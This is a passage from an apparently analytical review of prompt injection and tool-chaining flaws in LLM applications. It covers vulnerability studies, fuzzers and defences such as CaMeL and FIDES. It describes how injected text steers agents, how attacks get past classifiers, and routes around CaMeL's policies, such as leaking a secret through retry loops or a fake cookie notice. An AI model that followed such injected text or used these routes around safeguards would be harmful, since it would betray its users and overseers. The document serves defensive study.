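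The bank made this mistake at first, classifying the chatbot flaw as affecting only the user who typed the prompt. That was true of the researchers' first test, but anyone who could send the customer an invoice or a payment could supply the same text. The bank accepted this after the researchers explained it.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker can achieve. Stealing another user's data or acting on that user's behalf is "critical" if it needs no user interaction and "important" if it needs one or more clicks. Influencing only the model's output is a separate category. This is better than giving every injection the same score, but it may still understate the severity of a chain like Quarkslab's. That chain would apparently count only as "important" because it needs a click, even though an administrator whose job includes opening flagged conversations would make that click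 routinely.

Graphs can also help companies decide what to repair first. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests network security. The agent recorded ten findings and the connections between them. One finding of only medium severity started a path to control of the entire network. Turning off the old feature behind it would have been easy, but would have left parallel paths open.

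The agent also calculated each step's betweenness, a measure of how often the step lies on the shortest route between other steps. Two later steps scored highest, at 54.5 and 50.0, one of which was logging in as an administrator through the network's certificate system. Securing these steps would break more chains than fixing any single entry point, though an attacker may still have a route that avoids them. Betweenness also doesn't measure how reliably a step can be fixed. In the Quarkslab example, both the script and image paths depend on the model writing the attacker's markup, but that is the condition software can least reliably remove.

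Attackers are getting better at finding these connections. In April 2026, Microsoft said that advanced AI models could combine lower-severity flaws into working exploits on their own, according to TechInformed. A flaw that a company put off fixing because of its low severity score may therefore be riskier now than when it was scored.

### Flaws that may not connect

An attacker may not be able to connect every flaw on a list. Matsuoka proposes treating a chain as plausible when each link has been demonstrated separately, but as proven only when the whole chain has been observed. Separate demonstrations don't show that anyone has completed the chain or that each step would succeed as often when combined with the others. Matsuoka's own scenario is unproven by this standard. Researchers have demonstrated its components, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that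 combined them all.

Quarkslab's chain meets the standard because its testers report completing the takeover on the live system, though outsiders can examine only the laboratory version. The bank demonstration meets the standard for stealing an email address, but not for stealing money.

In December 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners published four flaws in Eurostar's chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists them as a way around the chatbot's safety rules, disclosure of internal information through prompt injection, self-XSS, and a failure to verify conversation and message IDs properly. Eurostar had fixed them by the time of publication.

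The last two closely resemble flaws in Quarkslab's chain. But mldangelo, a blogger who works on the security-testing tool Promptfoo, objects that Pen Test Partners never demonstrated an attack on another user. The server accepted invented conversation IDs such as "1" or "hello", but this doesn't prove that it would show one customer's conversation to another. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the chatbot also had no connection to sensitive customer data. mldangelo regards most of the findings as ordinary model behaviour or opportunities to strengthen the software, and the self-XSS as a minor bug worth fixing.

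That fairly describes what Pen Test Partners demonstrated. But they did not test whether an attacker could reach other people's conversations, because that would have been outside the permitted scope. They also warned that the flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to bookings or accounts.

FIRST has a similar scoring rule that analysts should count further damage only when they are confident an attacker can cause it. If a flaw reveals an administrator's password, but the analyst doesn't know of anywhere the attacker could use it, the score should cover only the disclosure. This prevents inflated scores but leaves open whether an attacker could do further damage, which the application's owner can often find out more easily than an outside researcher. Eurostar, for example, could have logged in to two test accounts, or opened two separate chats, and tried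 to load one conversation from the other.

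## How common these flaws are and how well they can be repaired

Nobody has measured what share of LLM applications contain an interaction flaw. Researchers have instead counted the flaws in public vulnerability records and built tools that look for new ones in source code. The totals vary widely, largely because the studies count different things.

### What the public records contain

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects used to build and run language models or connect them to other software. Nearly half (242) involved poor control over files, network addresses and similar resources, including 130 cases of path traversal, where a file name leads a program outside the folder it is supposed to use. Only 28, about 5%, were labelled as failures to check a model's output before using it. Many of the rest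 could have occurred in software without a model. In one product, for example, people removed from an organisation could still edit its prompts with their old login tokens.

Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether an attack needs the model. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays rewards for finding flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 records of flaws in them from three public databases. Five researchers independently labelled each record, reconstructing the route from the attacker to the damage. They judged 2,772 of the flaws to be unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, an attacker could exploit 75 without the model and 41 only with it. Ma and colleagues named the full set of 116 flaws LiLCVE and call the 41 that need the model LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities.

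| How the model takes part | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Its output runs as code or as an expression | 20 |
| Its output runs as a database query | 7 |
| It chooses a tool or writes the tool's arguments | 7 |
| A page displays its output unsafely | 4 |
| Other code interprets its output unsafely | 3 |

Of these 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) were rated critical. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much higher this rate is than usual. In the abstract, critical ratings are 15.5% more common than among other flaws in LLM software and 30.3% more common than in conventional software. In the body, the differences are 28.8% and 35.1%. The mix of flaws probably explains part of the gap, since nearly half of the 41 let an attacker run code on a server, which earns a high severity score whether or not a model wrote the code.

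*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent records: 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned LLM-related terms and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. Such advisories use labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of programming mistakes. The most frequent labels were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization, and the researchers found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLMs.

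They then took a random sample of 100 advisories about LLM-related packages and labelled them again, using a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security. The list includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much power. Thirty-seven advisories got more than one label.

That isn't a count of interaction flaws, because the most common label, supply-chain risk (44 advisories), can cover a flaw in almost any library that an LLM application uses. A narrower measure counts advisories that combine prompt injection with either excessive agency or unsafe handling of the model's output. Each of those pairs appears in ten advisories, and all three labels appear together in seven, so 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 advisories qualify.

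### Old bugs or a new kind of flaw

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian think most of these are old flaws that attackers reach by a new route, and the GitHub advisories seem to support this view. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, instead describes a new vulnerability "paradigm" called prompt-to-anything injection. Ma and colleagues also see a distinct pattern in the 41 flaws they examined, about two-thirds of which are injection or execution errors. The CWE catalogue also now has an entry, CWE-1426, for failing to check the output of generative AI.

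Much of this disagreement is about what to count. For example, LlamaIndex had a flaw (CVE-2024-12911) in which it ran model-written SQL on a SQLite database, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the server. It would be correct to record this either as a very old coding error, running a database command without restricting it, or as an attack path in which a model turned an ordinary sentence into a command.

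On the available evidence, most of the coding errors are of long-known types, reached by new paths. A developer needs to know the coding error to repair the flaw, and the repair works whether a person or a model wrote the query. The path matters more to someone searching for the flaw, because a scanner that follows a visitor's text through the code will usually lose track of it when the application sends it to a model.

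However, the GitHub study is weaker evidence against new kinds of flaw than it appears. People who write advisories choose from an existing catalogue of weaknesses, so their labels would rarely reveal a new class even if there were one. An advisory also has to name a package and the affected versions. When an assistant leaks data because its owner connected three tools that each work as intended, there may be no package to name. These records are therefore especially likely to omit the flaws that are most plausibly new.

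Hosted services are largely missing too. The attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini affected products that run on their makers' servers, where the makers fixed the flaws. A study of open-source packages can't show how common such flaws are in hosted services.

The search method also affects the results. Shifat and colleagues found 295 advisories by keyword, but 35 of them concerned packages with no real connection to LLMs. Their search would also have missed LLM-related advisories that contained none of the keywords. Wang, Zhao and colleagues selected their 529 records from a set of 597, of which 397 came from Huntr, so their results partly reflect what Huntr's bounty hunters chose to look for.

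The percentage depends just as much on the total chosen. The 41 flaws that need a model are 35% of LiLCVE but only 1.4% of the 2,888 records that Ma and colleagues started with. In an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities in the LLM supply chain, they found only 11 (0.9%) that needed the model. These percentages don't measure the chance that a given application is vulnerable, because the records leave out applications with no reported flaws.

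### Tracing data from source to sink

Searching directly for flaws avoids some of these problems. Taint analysis is the standard automated method for finding injection flaws. A program reads the code, marks data from a source as tainted, and follows that data through each assignment and function call. If the data can reach a sink without an adequate check, the program reports a possible flaw. In an LLM application, the program can't follow the data through the model, because the user's text goes in and different text comes out.

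He and colleagues deal with this by treating the model's response as a source. Their tool, TaintP2X, recognises responses from 49 model providers' interfaces and 48 common gateway interfaces and traces them to 236 functions that could do harm. It then uses a language model to discard reports where no outsider can influence the prompt or where the code already checks the response properly.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. It also searched 4,772 open-source repositories and reported 101 code paths in 75 projects; 74 of those paths led to code or command execution. So far developers have confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five of them. Many of the other reports may be correct, but a path doesn't prove that an attacker can make the model produce the necessary output.

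### Testing agents automatically

Fuzzing can provide that proof. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, keeps the most promising ones and alters them. The usual random changes to individual bytes don't work well on an agent, because the input has to be a sentence that makes the model choose a particular tool.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer for agents. It searches the agent's code for chains of function calls that end at a sink. Programmers usually name functions after what they do, so a language model can use the names to write a request that should trigger the chain. AgentFuzz sends the request, then scores how close the agent came to the sink and how well its actions matched the intended task. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the task. If the agent chose the right tool but didn't reach the sink,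 AgentFuzz changes the data in the request.

In one popular agent, a document-search tool evaluated part of its input as code, but only if the input contained a certain keyword. AgentFuzz identified this condition from the agent's code and added the keyword to its request. It then inserted a harmless test command and confirmed that the command reached the sink. The agent should have treated the input only as text. The developers have since patched the flaw.

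The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 sinks. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and 23 of the flaws have received CVE numbers. LLMSmith, the older tool that mainly searches source code, found ten of these flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

Liu and colleagues then showed that all 34 flaws were exploitable. In 14 cases they needed prompt injection to overcome restrictions in the prompt or refusals by the model, and in five they had to escape from a sandbox. They observe that agent developers often put a security rule in the prompt when a check in code would have worked. TaskWeaver, a Microsoft project, for example, told its planning model to reject requests that contained security risks.

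The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, but almost all the flaws counted in that total were ones AgentFuzz itself had found. A check of 83 randomly chosen sinks that AgentFuzz hadn't flagged is a better guide. One was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among the roughly 800 unflagged sinks, and its detection rate would be below 80%, though one case is a weak basis for an estimate. In that case, the agent stored the attacker's text during one message and used it unsafely during the next, so a test that sent only one message couldn't have exposed the flaw.

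### What newer tools have found

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tests sequences of tools. In its main example, an agent looks online for a fix to a software bug, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that the agent will run. The researchers tested 20 agents with 998 tools and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool.

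These results are good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses attack paths. They don't show that each path involves a new coding error, because ChainFuzzer starts with tools whose own inputs can reach a dangerous function. Someone reviewing such a tool alone could see that hostile input would be harmful, but not that a web page could provide it. If several sequences end at the same tool, repairing it may remove several of the 365 flaws.

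A related fuzzer, AgentDoS, looks for requests that make an agent consume excessive resources. According to *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, the fuzzer found 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

Results for MCP servers are very different. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories for command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal, and confirmed 106 new flaws. It traces data through a server's code, then refines a prompt until a model triggers the suspected flaw. One of the flaws was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its server inserted a file name into a shell command without escaping special characters, so an attacker could run commands with full administrator rights inside bytebot's container.

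Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested only 273 MCP servers but found 253 flaws, spread across 118 of them. About two-thirds were relatively minor. In these, tools either repeated hostile text in their output without encoding it or allowed log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. *ToFu* also found 74 flaws of the three types that VIPER-MCP covers. That is about 0.27 per server, roughly 100 times VIPER-MCP's 0.0027 per repository.

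The samples may differ, but the two tools also have very different standards for what counts as a flaw. VIPER-MCP counts a flaw only if it can write a prompt that makes a model trigger it, so it misses flaws for which it can't find a working prompt. ToFu sends hostile arguments directly to the tool being tested, so some of the flaws it counts may be difficult to exploit through a real assistant. It also checks the tool against its own description, so a tool that is supposed to read files in one folder fails if it opens a file elsewhere.

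Ananto and colleagues give a good reason to test tools this way. In laboratory tests of six orchestration frameworks, they asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. The orchestration code parsed the repeated text as a genuine call and executed it, which gave the attacker exact control over the arguments. Tools therefore have to check their arguments themselves rather than rely on the model to keep hostile ones out. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its permitted folder on the researchers' computer.

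ToFu's results needed a lot of manual checking. It initially reported 508 possible flaws, and the researchers verified about half of them. As part of this checking, they had to decide what each server was for, since running a script isn't a flaw in a tool designed to run scripts.

### How well developers and AI repair the flaws

Developers had fixed about 80% of the flaws in the GitHub advisories by the time Shifat and colleagues collected them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found fixes for 300 of their 529 older flaws, or 57%. The studies selected their records differently, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean developers have improved. About 8% of the 300 fixes were ineffective, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred as a result.

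Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could fix the flaws in LiLCVE, using all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. Two of the tools could handle only Python projects. A patch counted as successful only if the software still built, resisted several versions of the attack and passed tests of its normal functions. The security tests used prepared hostile outputs rather than generating them with a live model. This was sensible because the repaired code should be safe whatever the model outputs.

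On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws. This was 10.8 percentage points below their success rate on the other 75 flaws in LiLCVE, and 15.5 points below the rate the researchers give for conventional software. One passage in the paper gives 10.8 points as the gap with conventional flaws, but the detailed results match the comparison with the 75. The table shows the results for OpenHands, the repair tool in the most successful combination.

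| Model used with OpenHands | LLM-in-the-loop flaws repaired | Other LiLCVE flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 of 41 (7%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 of 41 (29%) | 39 of 75 (52%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17 of 41 (41%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 22 of 41 (54%) | 42 of 75 (56%) |

None of these models is among the strongest available now. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2-Codex raised the number of successful repairs from 3 to 22, so the study probably understates what current models can do. The gap between the two groups of flaws also nearly disappeared with GPT-5.2-Codex, though it remained large with the same model in some of the other repair tools. It is therefore unclear whether LLM-in-the-loop flaws are harder than others for newer models to repair.

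Ma and colleagues argue that LLM-in-the-loop flaws are harder to repair even after accounting for other differences. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for these flaws than for the others. After adjusting for the repair tool and model, programming language, severity and year, the odds were 22% lower, but they give no margin of error for that figure. These flaws may be harder to repair simply because they require larger changes. The developers' own fixes changed a median of 43 lines for these flaws, compared with 14 for the others.

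The repair tools generally did better on generated code, where the dangerous function call is usually easy to locate. They did worst on unsafe display of model output, where 15 of the 20 combinations repaired none of the flaws. However, the test included only four such flaws, and two for the Python-only tools.

Of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch, 72% either stopped the attack or kept the software's normal functions working, but not both. In 219 of them, the normal functions still worked but some version of the attack remained possible. Another 120 stopped the attack but broke a normal function.

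An AI repair tool's patch for the LlamaIndex flaw blocked any query containing the word "attach", the SQLite command that the attacker needed, including harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers instead used SQLite's permission system to refuse the operation itself, so they didn't have to guess a query's purpose from its wording.

Another AI-written patch was meant to stop cross-site scripting in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, by encoding HTML in the code that processes messages. But messages that already had a certain format skipped that code, so one version of the attack still worked. The developers restored the protection at the point where the page displays messages, which every message passes through.

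## Which design lessons carry over, and which do not

The developers of ChuanhuChatGPT fixed its display flaw by placing the check where every message must pass through it, which is an old principle of web security. Web developers also give each component as few permissions as possible, keep code separate from data, and try to make all components interpret the same input in the same way. Checking every message and limiting permissions carry over to LLM applications with little change. The other two principles are harder to apply to the model, because it takes in instructions and data together and has no fixed rules for interpreting either.

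### Check every access

In a web application, an ownership check stops one customer from accessing another's orders. It has to run on every request, because an attacker needs only one route that skips it.

An LLM application can run the same check in the code that executes tool calls, using the identity from the login session. Singh and colleagues map OWASP's "excessive agency" risk to two long-known weaknesses, missing authorization and missing authentication. Document search needs the check too. Natanzi and Tang point out that a retrieval system can give users documents they shouldn't see even if the model is safe. The search code therefore has to leave those documents out before it builds the prompt.

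An ownership check establishes only that the user is allowed to take an action, which is usually true in an indirect injection. For example, an employee may be allowed to forward a confidential email, but harm results when the model forwards it because an attacker's text asked it to. A tool call has no equivalent of a website's anti-forgery token to show that the user intended it, because the model writes the call after reading text from the user and from outside sources.

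The check also has to cover what a request contains. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report. The agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox could send approved requests for it. With the sandbox alone, no attack did any harm, but the agent couldn't upload anything, so only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Adding the outside program restored the uploads, but the program also sent out secrets. It checked only a request's destination, so an injected instruction could add a secret to a request for the approved service.

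In the next test, the program refused any request containing a complete line from a secret file. Every harmless upload still worked, but two attacks got through by sending a secret value without the name that preceded it on its line. In a further test, a rule specifying exactly what the agent could publish blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. When the rule ignored those differences, it allowed the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. These small tests of a single model suggest that a program can check a report with a few known fields much more reliably than it can check free text.

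### Grant least privilege

Web developers limit what each component may do so that a flaw in it causes less damage. If a shop's search page uses a database account that can read only the product catalogue, an SQL injection is still possible there, but it exposes only the catalogue. LLM applications need this protection more than most websites do, because anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to use the model's tools.

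Permissions are harder to choose for a general assistant than for a chatbot with one job, because the assistant may need to read email for one request and pay a bill for the next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which is very little. Like Meta's Rule of Two, this is safe but rules out many of the tasks people want an assistant for.

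Permissions can also depend on the task. Progent has the model write a policy for each request, specifying which tools it may use and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces the policy. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. In the developers' results with GPT-4o, as quoted by Singh and Srinivasa, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

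It did much worse when *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The policies let attacks through on 14 of the models. They also blocked calls the agent needed, and task completion fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models followed injected instructions more readily and their policies didn't make up for it. A developer who knows an application's tasks in advance can avoid this by writing the permissions by hand.

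### Keep code apart from data

Prepared statements protect against SQL injection because the database fixes a command's structure before it handles the user's input. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults made such flaws rare only after a decade of breaches. David C warns that LLM applications could go through a similar wave of breaches.

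David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, because a prompt has no placeholder whose contents a model must treat only as data. Organisations should therefore manage prompt injection as a lasting risk. They can make attacks harder, monitor for failed tool calls that may reveal an attacker experimenting, and, most importantly, use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not be suitable for an LLM.

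*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) agrees that models are likely to remain vulnerable, but argues that a system built around one can still be secure. Its guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

These positions are compatible, and the NCSC article recommends the paper. A prepared statement fixes the command before hostile text arrives, but it doesn't make that text harmless in general. A program can do something similar for an agent by fixing its tool calls before a model reads any outside text. But a database only stores or compares the text, whereas an assistant usually has a model read it, and the text can influence what that model writes.

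### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which differ in how much the agent may do after reading untrusted text.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Text in the results can do nothing, but a user's message can influence which action the model picks |
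| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
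| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which can call models without tools | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

Map-reduce suits a task like finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. An attacker can get a hostile file classified as an invoice, but could get the same result with a fake invoice.

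In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model refers to untrusted text only by variable name. It might have a second model find an address in a document and store it as VAR, then issue a command to email VAR. Ordinary software replaces VAR with the address when it sends the email, so the planning model never reads the document's contents.

The restrictions reduce usefulness more in some applications than in others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if the model writes the query and the analysis code but never reads the results, it can't judge whether they answer the question.

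Google's Chrome agent uses part of the same idea when it chooses which sites are relevant to a task.

### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system that writes a program first. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise this week's emails about a project and send the summary to Dana, a manager whose address is in the request. One of the emails, sent by an outsider, contains a hidden instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to the sender.

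An ordinary agent reads the emails and then decides what to do next, so it may decide to forward the message. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL avoids this. A privileged model writes a complete Python program using only the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
emails  = search_email("project", since="Monday")
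summary = quarantined_model("Summarise progress", emails)
send_email(to=address_in_request, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line stores the emails in a variable that the privileged model never reads. The second line passes them to a quarantined model. That model may follow the hidden instruction, but it has no tools and can only return text. The program has no line that forwards a message, and nothing in the emails can add one.

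The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the emails' labels. Before the third line sends anything, code checks the call against a security policy. Dana's address came from the employee's request, so the policy can accept it as a destination.

The developer's email labels determine whether Dana may receive the summary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that an email's permitted readers should be its sender and recipients. If one of the project emails didn't go to Dana, a policy based on those labels would block the summary, even though the employee asked to send it to her. The developer would have to relax the rule or let the employee approve an exception.

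The policy matters more if the employee asks the assistant to send the summary to an address given in one of the emails. The program would still send only one message, but whoever wrote that email would choose the recipient. A policy that accepts only addresses from the user's request or a trusted address book would stop this.

### Labels and FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relies on information-flow control. It labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy and enforces in code where data with each label may go. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and the software checks each step, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance.

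When a system combines data, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as each input's label. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Dana may read one document, and Ben, Dana and Eli may read another, only Ben and Dana may read a summary of both.

FIDES stores untrusted data from tools in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names, so the conversation stays trusted. One of its basic policies permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced it, and another permits sending a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can apply the policies separately or relax them for some arguments, such as the body of a message.

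Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. FIDES can have a quarantined model check for one, with software restricting the answer to yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, which leaves no room for an attacker's instructions. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into another variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

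A stranger can still get a bogus meeting added by sending a convincing request for one. The policy also needs an exception for the yes-or-no answer, because that answer comes from untrusted text.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against injections that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The count excludes some attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful, for example because a policy had blocked the action.

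They also report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent that was also subject to policy checks. On an equal-weighted average of the four environments, an unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks, an ordinary agent with checks 42%, and FIDES with checks 50%. The variables therefore recovered only a small part of the drop in completed tasks caused by the policies. FIDES did better with a stronger model. In the travel environment, it completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

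CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues, who developed CapLite, found a much larger gap when they tested smaller models. The table shows averages over the 15 models they tested, with attacks counted over 13,935 attempts.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
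| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks were on a single model. But small models often wrote programs that didn't run, and one model did this in 68% of runs. CaMeL gives the model up to ten tries to repair a program, which helps explain why CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

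CapLite uses fixed code instead of security rules written by the model. The code works out from the tools' descriptions which arguments matter, such as a payment's recipient and amount. CapLite allows an action only if the user's request states those values. In the email example, it would accept Dana's address from the request, but if the employee had written only "my manager", it would have to ask for confirmation. In the tests, such questions counted as failures. The tests left out 20 attacks per model that tried only to change the agent's final answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent.

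Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack in the completed runs, but reduced successful tasks to 18 of 48, about half as many as without the checks. Banking is a hard case because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and act on the contents. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to how CaMeL would perform with a smaller model or on a task that depends heavily on outside documents.

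### What these designs leave open

Fixing the tool calls doesn't make their contents true. The outsider's email could make the quarantined model tell Dana that the project is finished, or ask Dana to approve a suspicious request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated model could also hide sensitive information in a reply using invisible characters. A secrecy policy can keep that information from reaching an outsider, but no label shows whether a summary is accurate.

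False content can also influence which part of a fixed program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes branches in advance for likely situations, such as a cookie notice blocking the page. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent followed the planning model's instructions for closing such notices, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

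The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. That is impressive for a planner that can't see the screen, but it's a large loss for the user.

Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text are harder still. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Under a broader definition used by Costa and colleagues, more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks qualify. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require a change of plan. For instance, a shopping site may tell the agent to log in first, or an email may contain a code the agent needs. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models tested.

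The test was unfavourable to CaMeL by design. The researchers also told agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way to handle unexpected steps. But real assignments often include such steps, and a program written in advance can't follow an instruction nobody anticipated.

Sometimes the user asks the agent to obey an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both times the attack succeeded, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could mark such text as trusted. Without that ability, it blocked the attack but also failed legitimate tasks of the same kind.

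In this situation, CaMeL can even return control of the tools to the attacker. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests without policy checks, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model complied by writing a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file's contents determined the agent's actions.

Mistakes in labels and policies create further gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss secrets revealed when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and keeps its public label. An email sent only when the variable is unchanged therefore reveals that the balance is high. An outsider would struggle to exploit this, because CaMeL writes the program before any model reads the outsider's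 text.

CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover its retry loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so about 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. FIDES doesn't track leaks through the choice of actions, because its designers judged that tracking them would block too much useful work.

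Developers can handle many blocked actions by asking the user to approve them, but people tire of frequent requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reviewing an email on a desktop screen a fairly low burden, and reviewing one through a voice interface much harder. Users also can't see a message hidden in invisible characters, however carefully they read.

### Classifiers and model training

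Classifiers, model training and spotlighting (marking outside text with special delimiters) all leave the agent free to change its plans. None of these methods guarantees that a particular action can't happen, and attackers have defeated many filters by adapting to them.

Li and colleagues used AgentDyn to compare these methods with the stricter designs. The last two rows of the table show Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. All other rows are for GPT-4o. PromptGuard2 and PIGuard are classifiers. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but has a model decide whether later departures from it are acceptable.

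| Defence | Completed without an attack | Completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |

Model training kept the agent most useful. With Meta SecAlign, the agent completed over half the tasks even under attack, but 9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Among the classifiers, PIGuard stopped most attacks by treating even helpful instructions as hostile, so the agent couldn't do its job. PromptGuard2 kept the agent useful when there was no attack, but under attack it discarded entire tool results, including the information the agent needed.

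Li and colleagues chose these older models partly because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack wording. The attacks were also fairly simple. The percentages therefore don't predict how a current product would perform, and a low success rate against a fixed attack is weak evidence that a product would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

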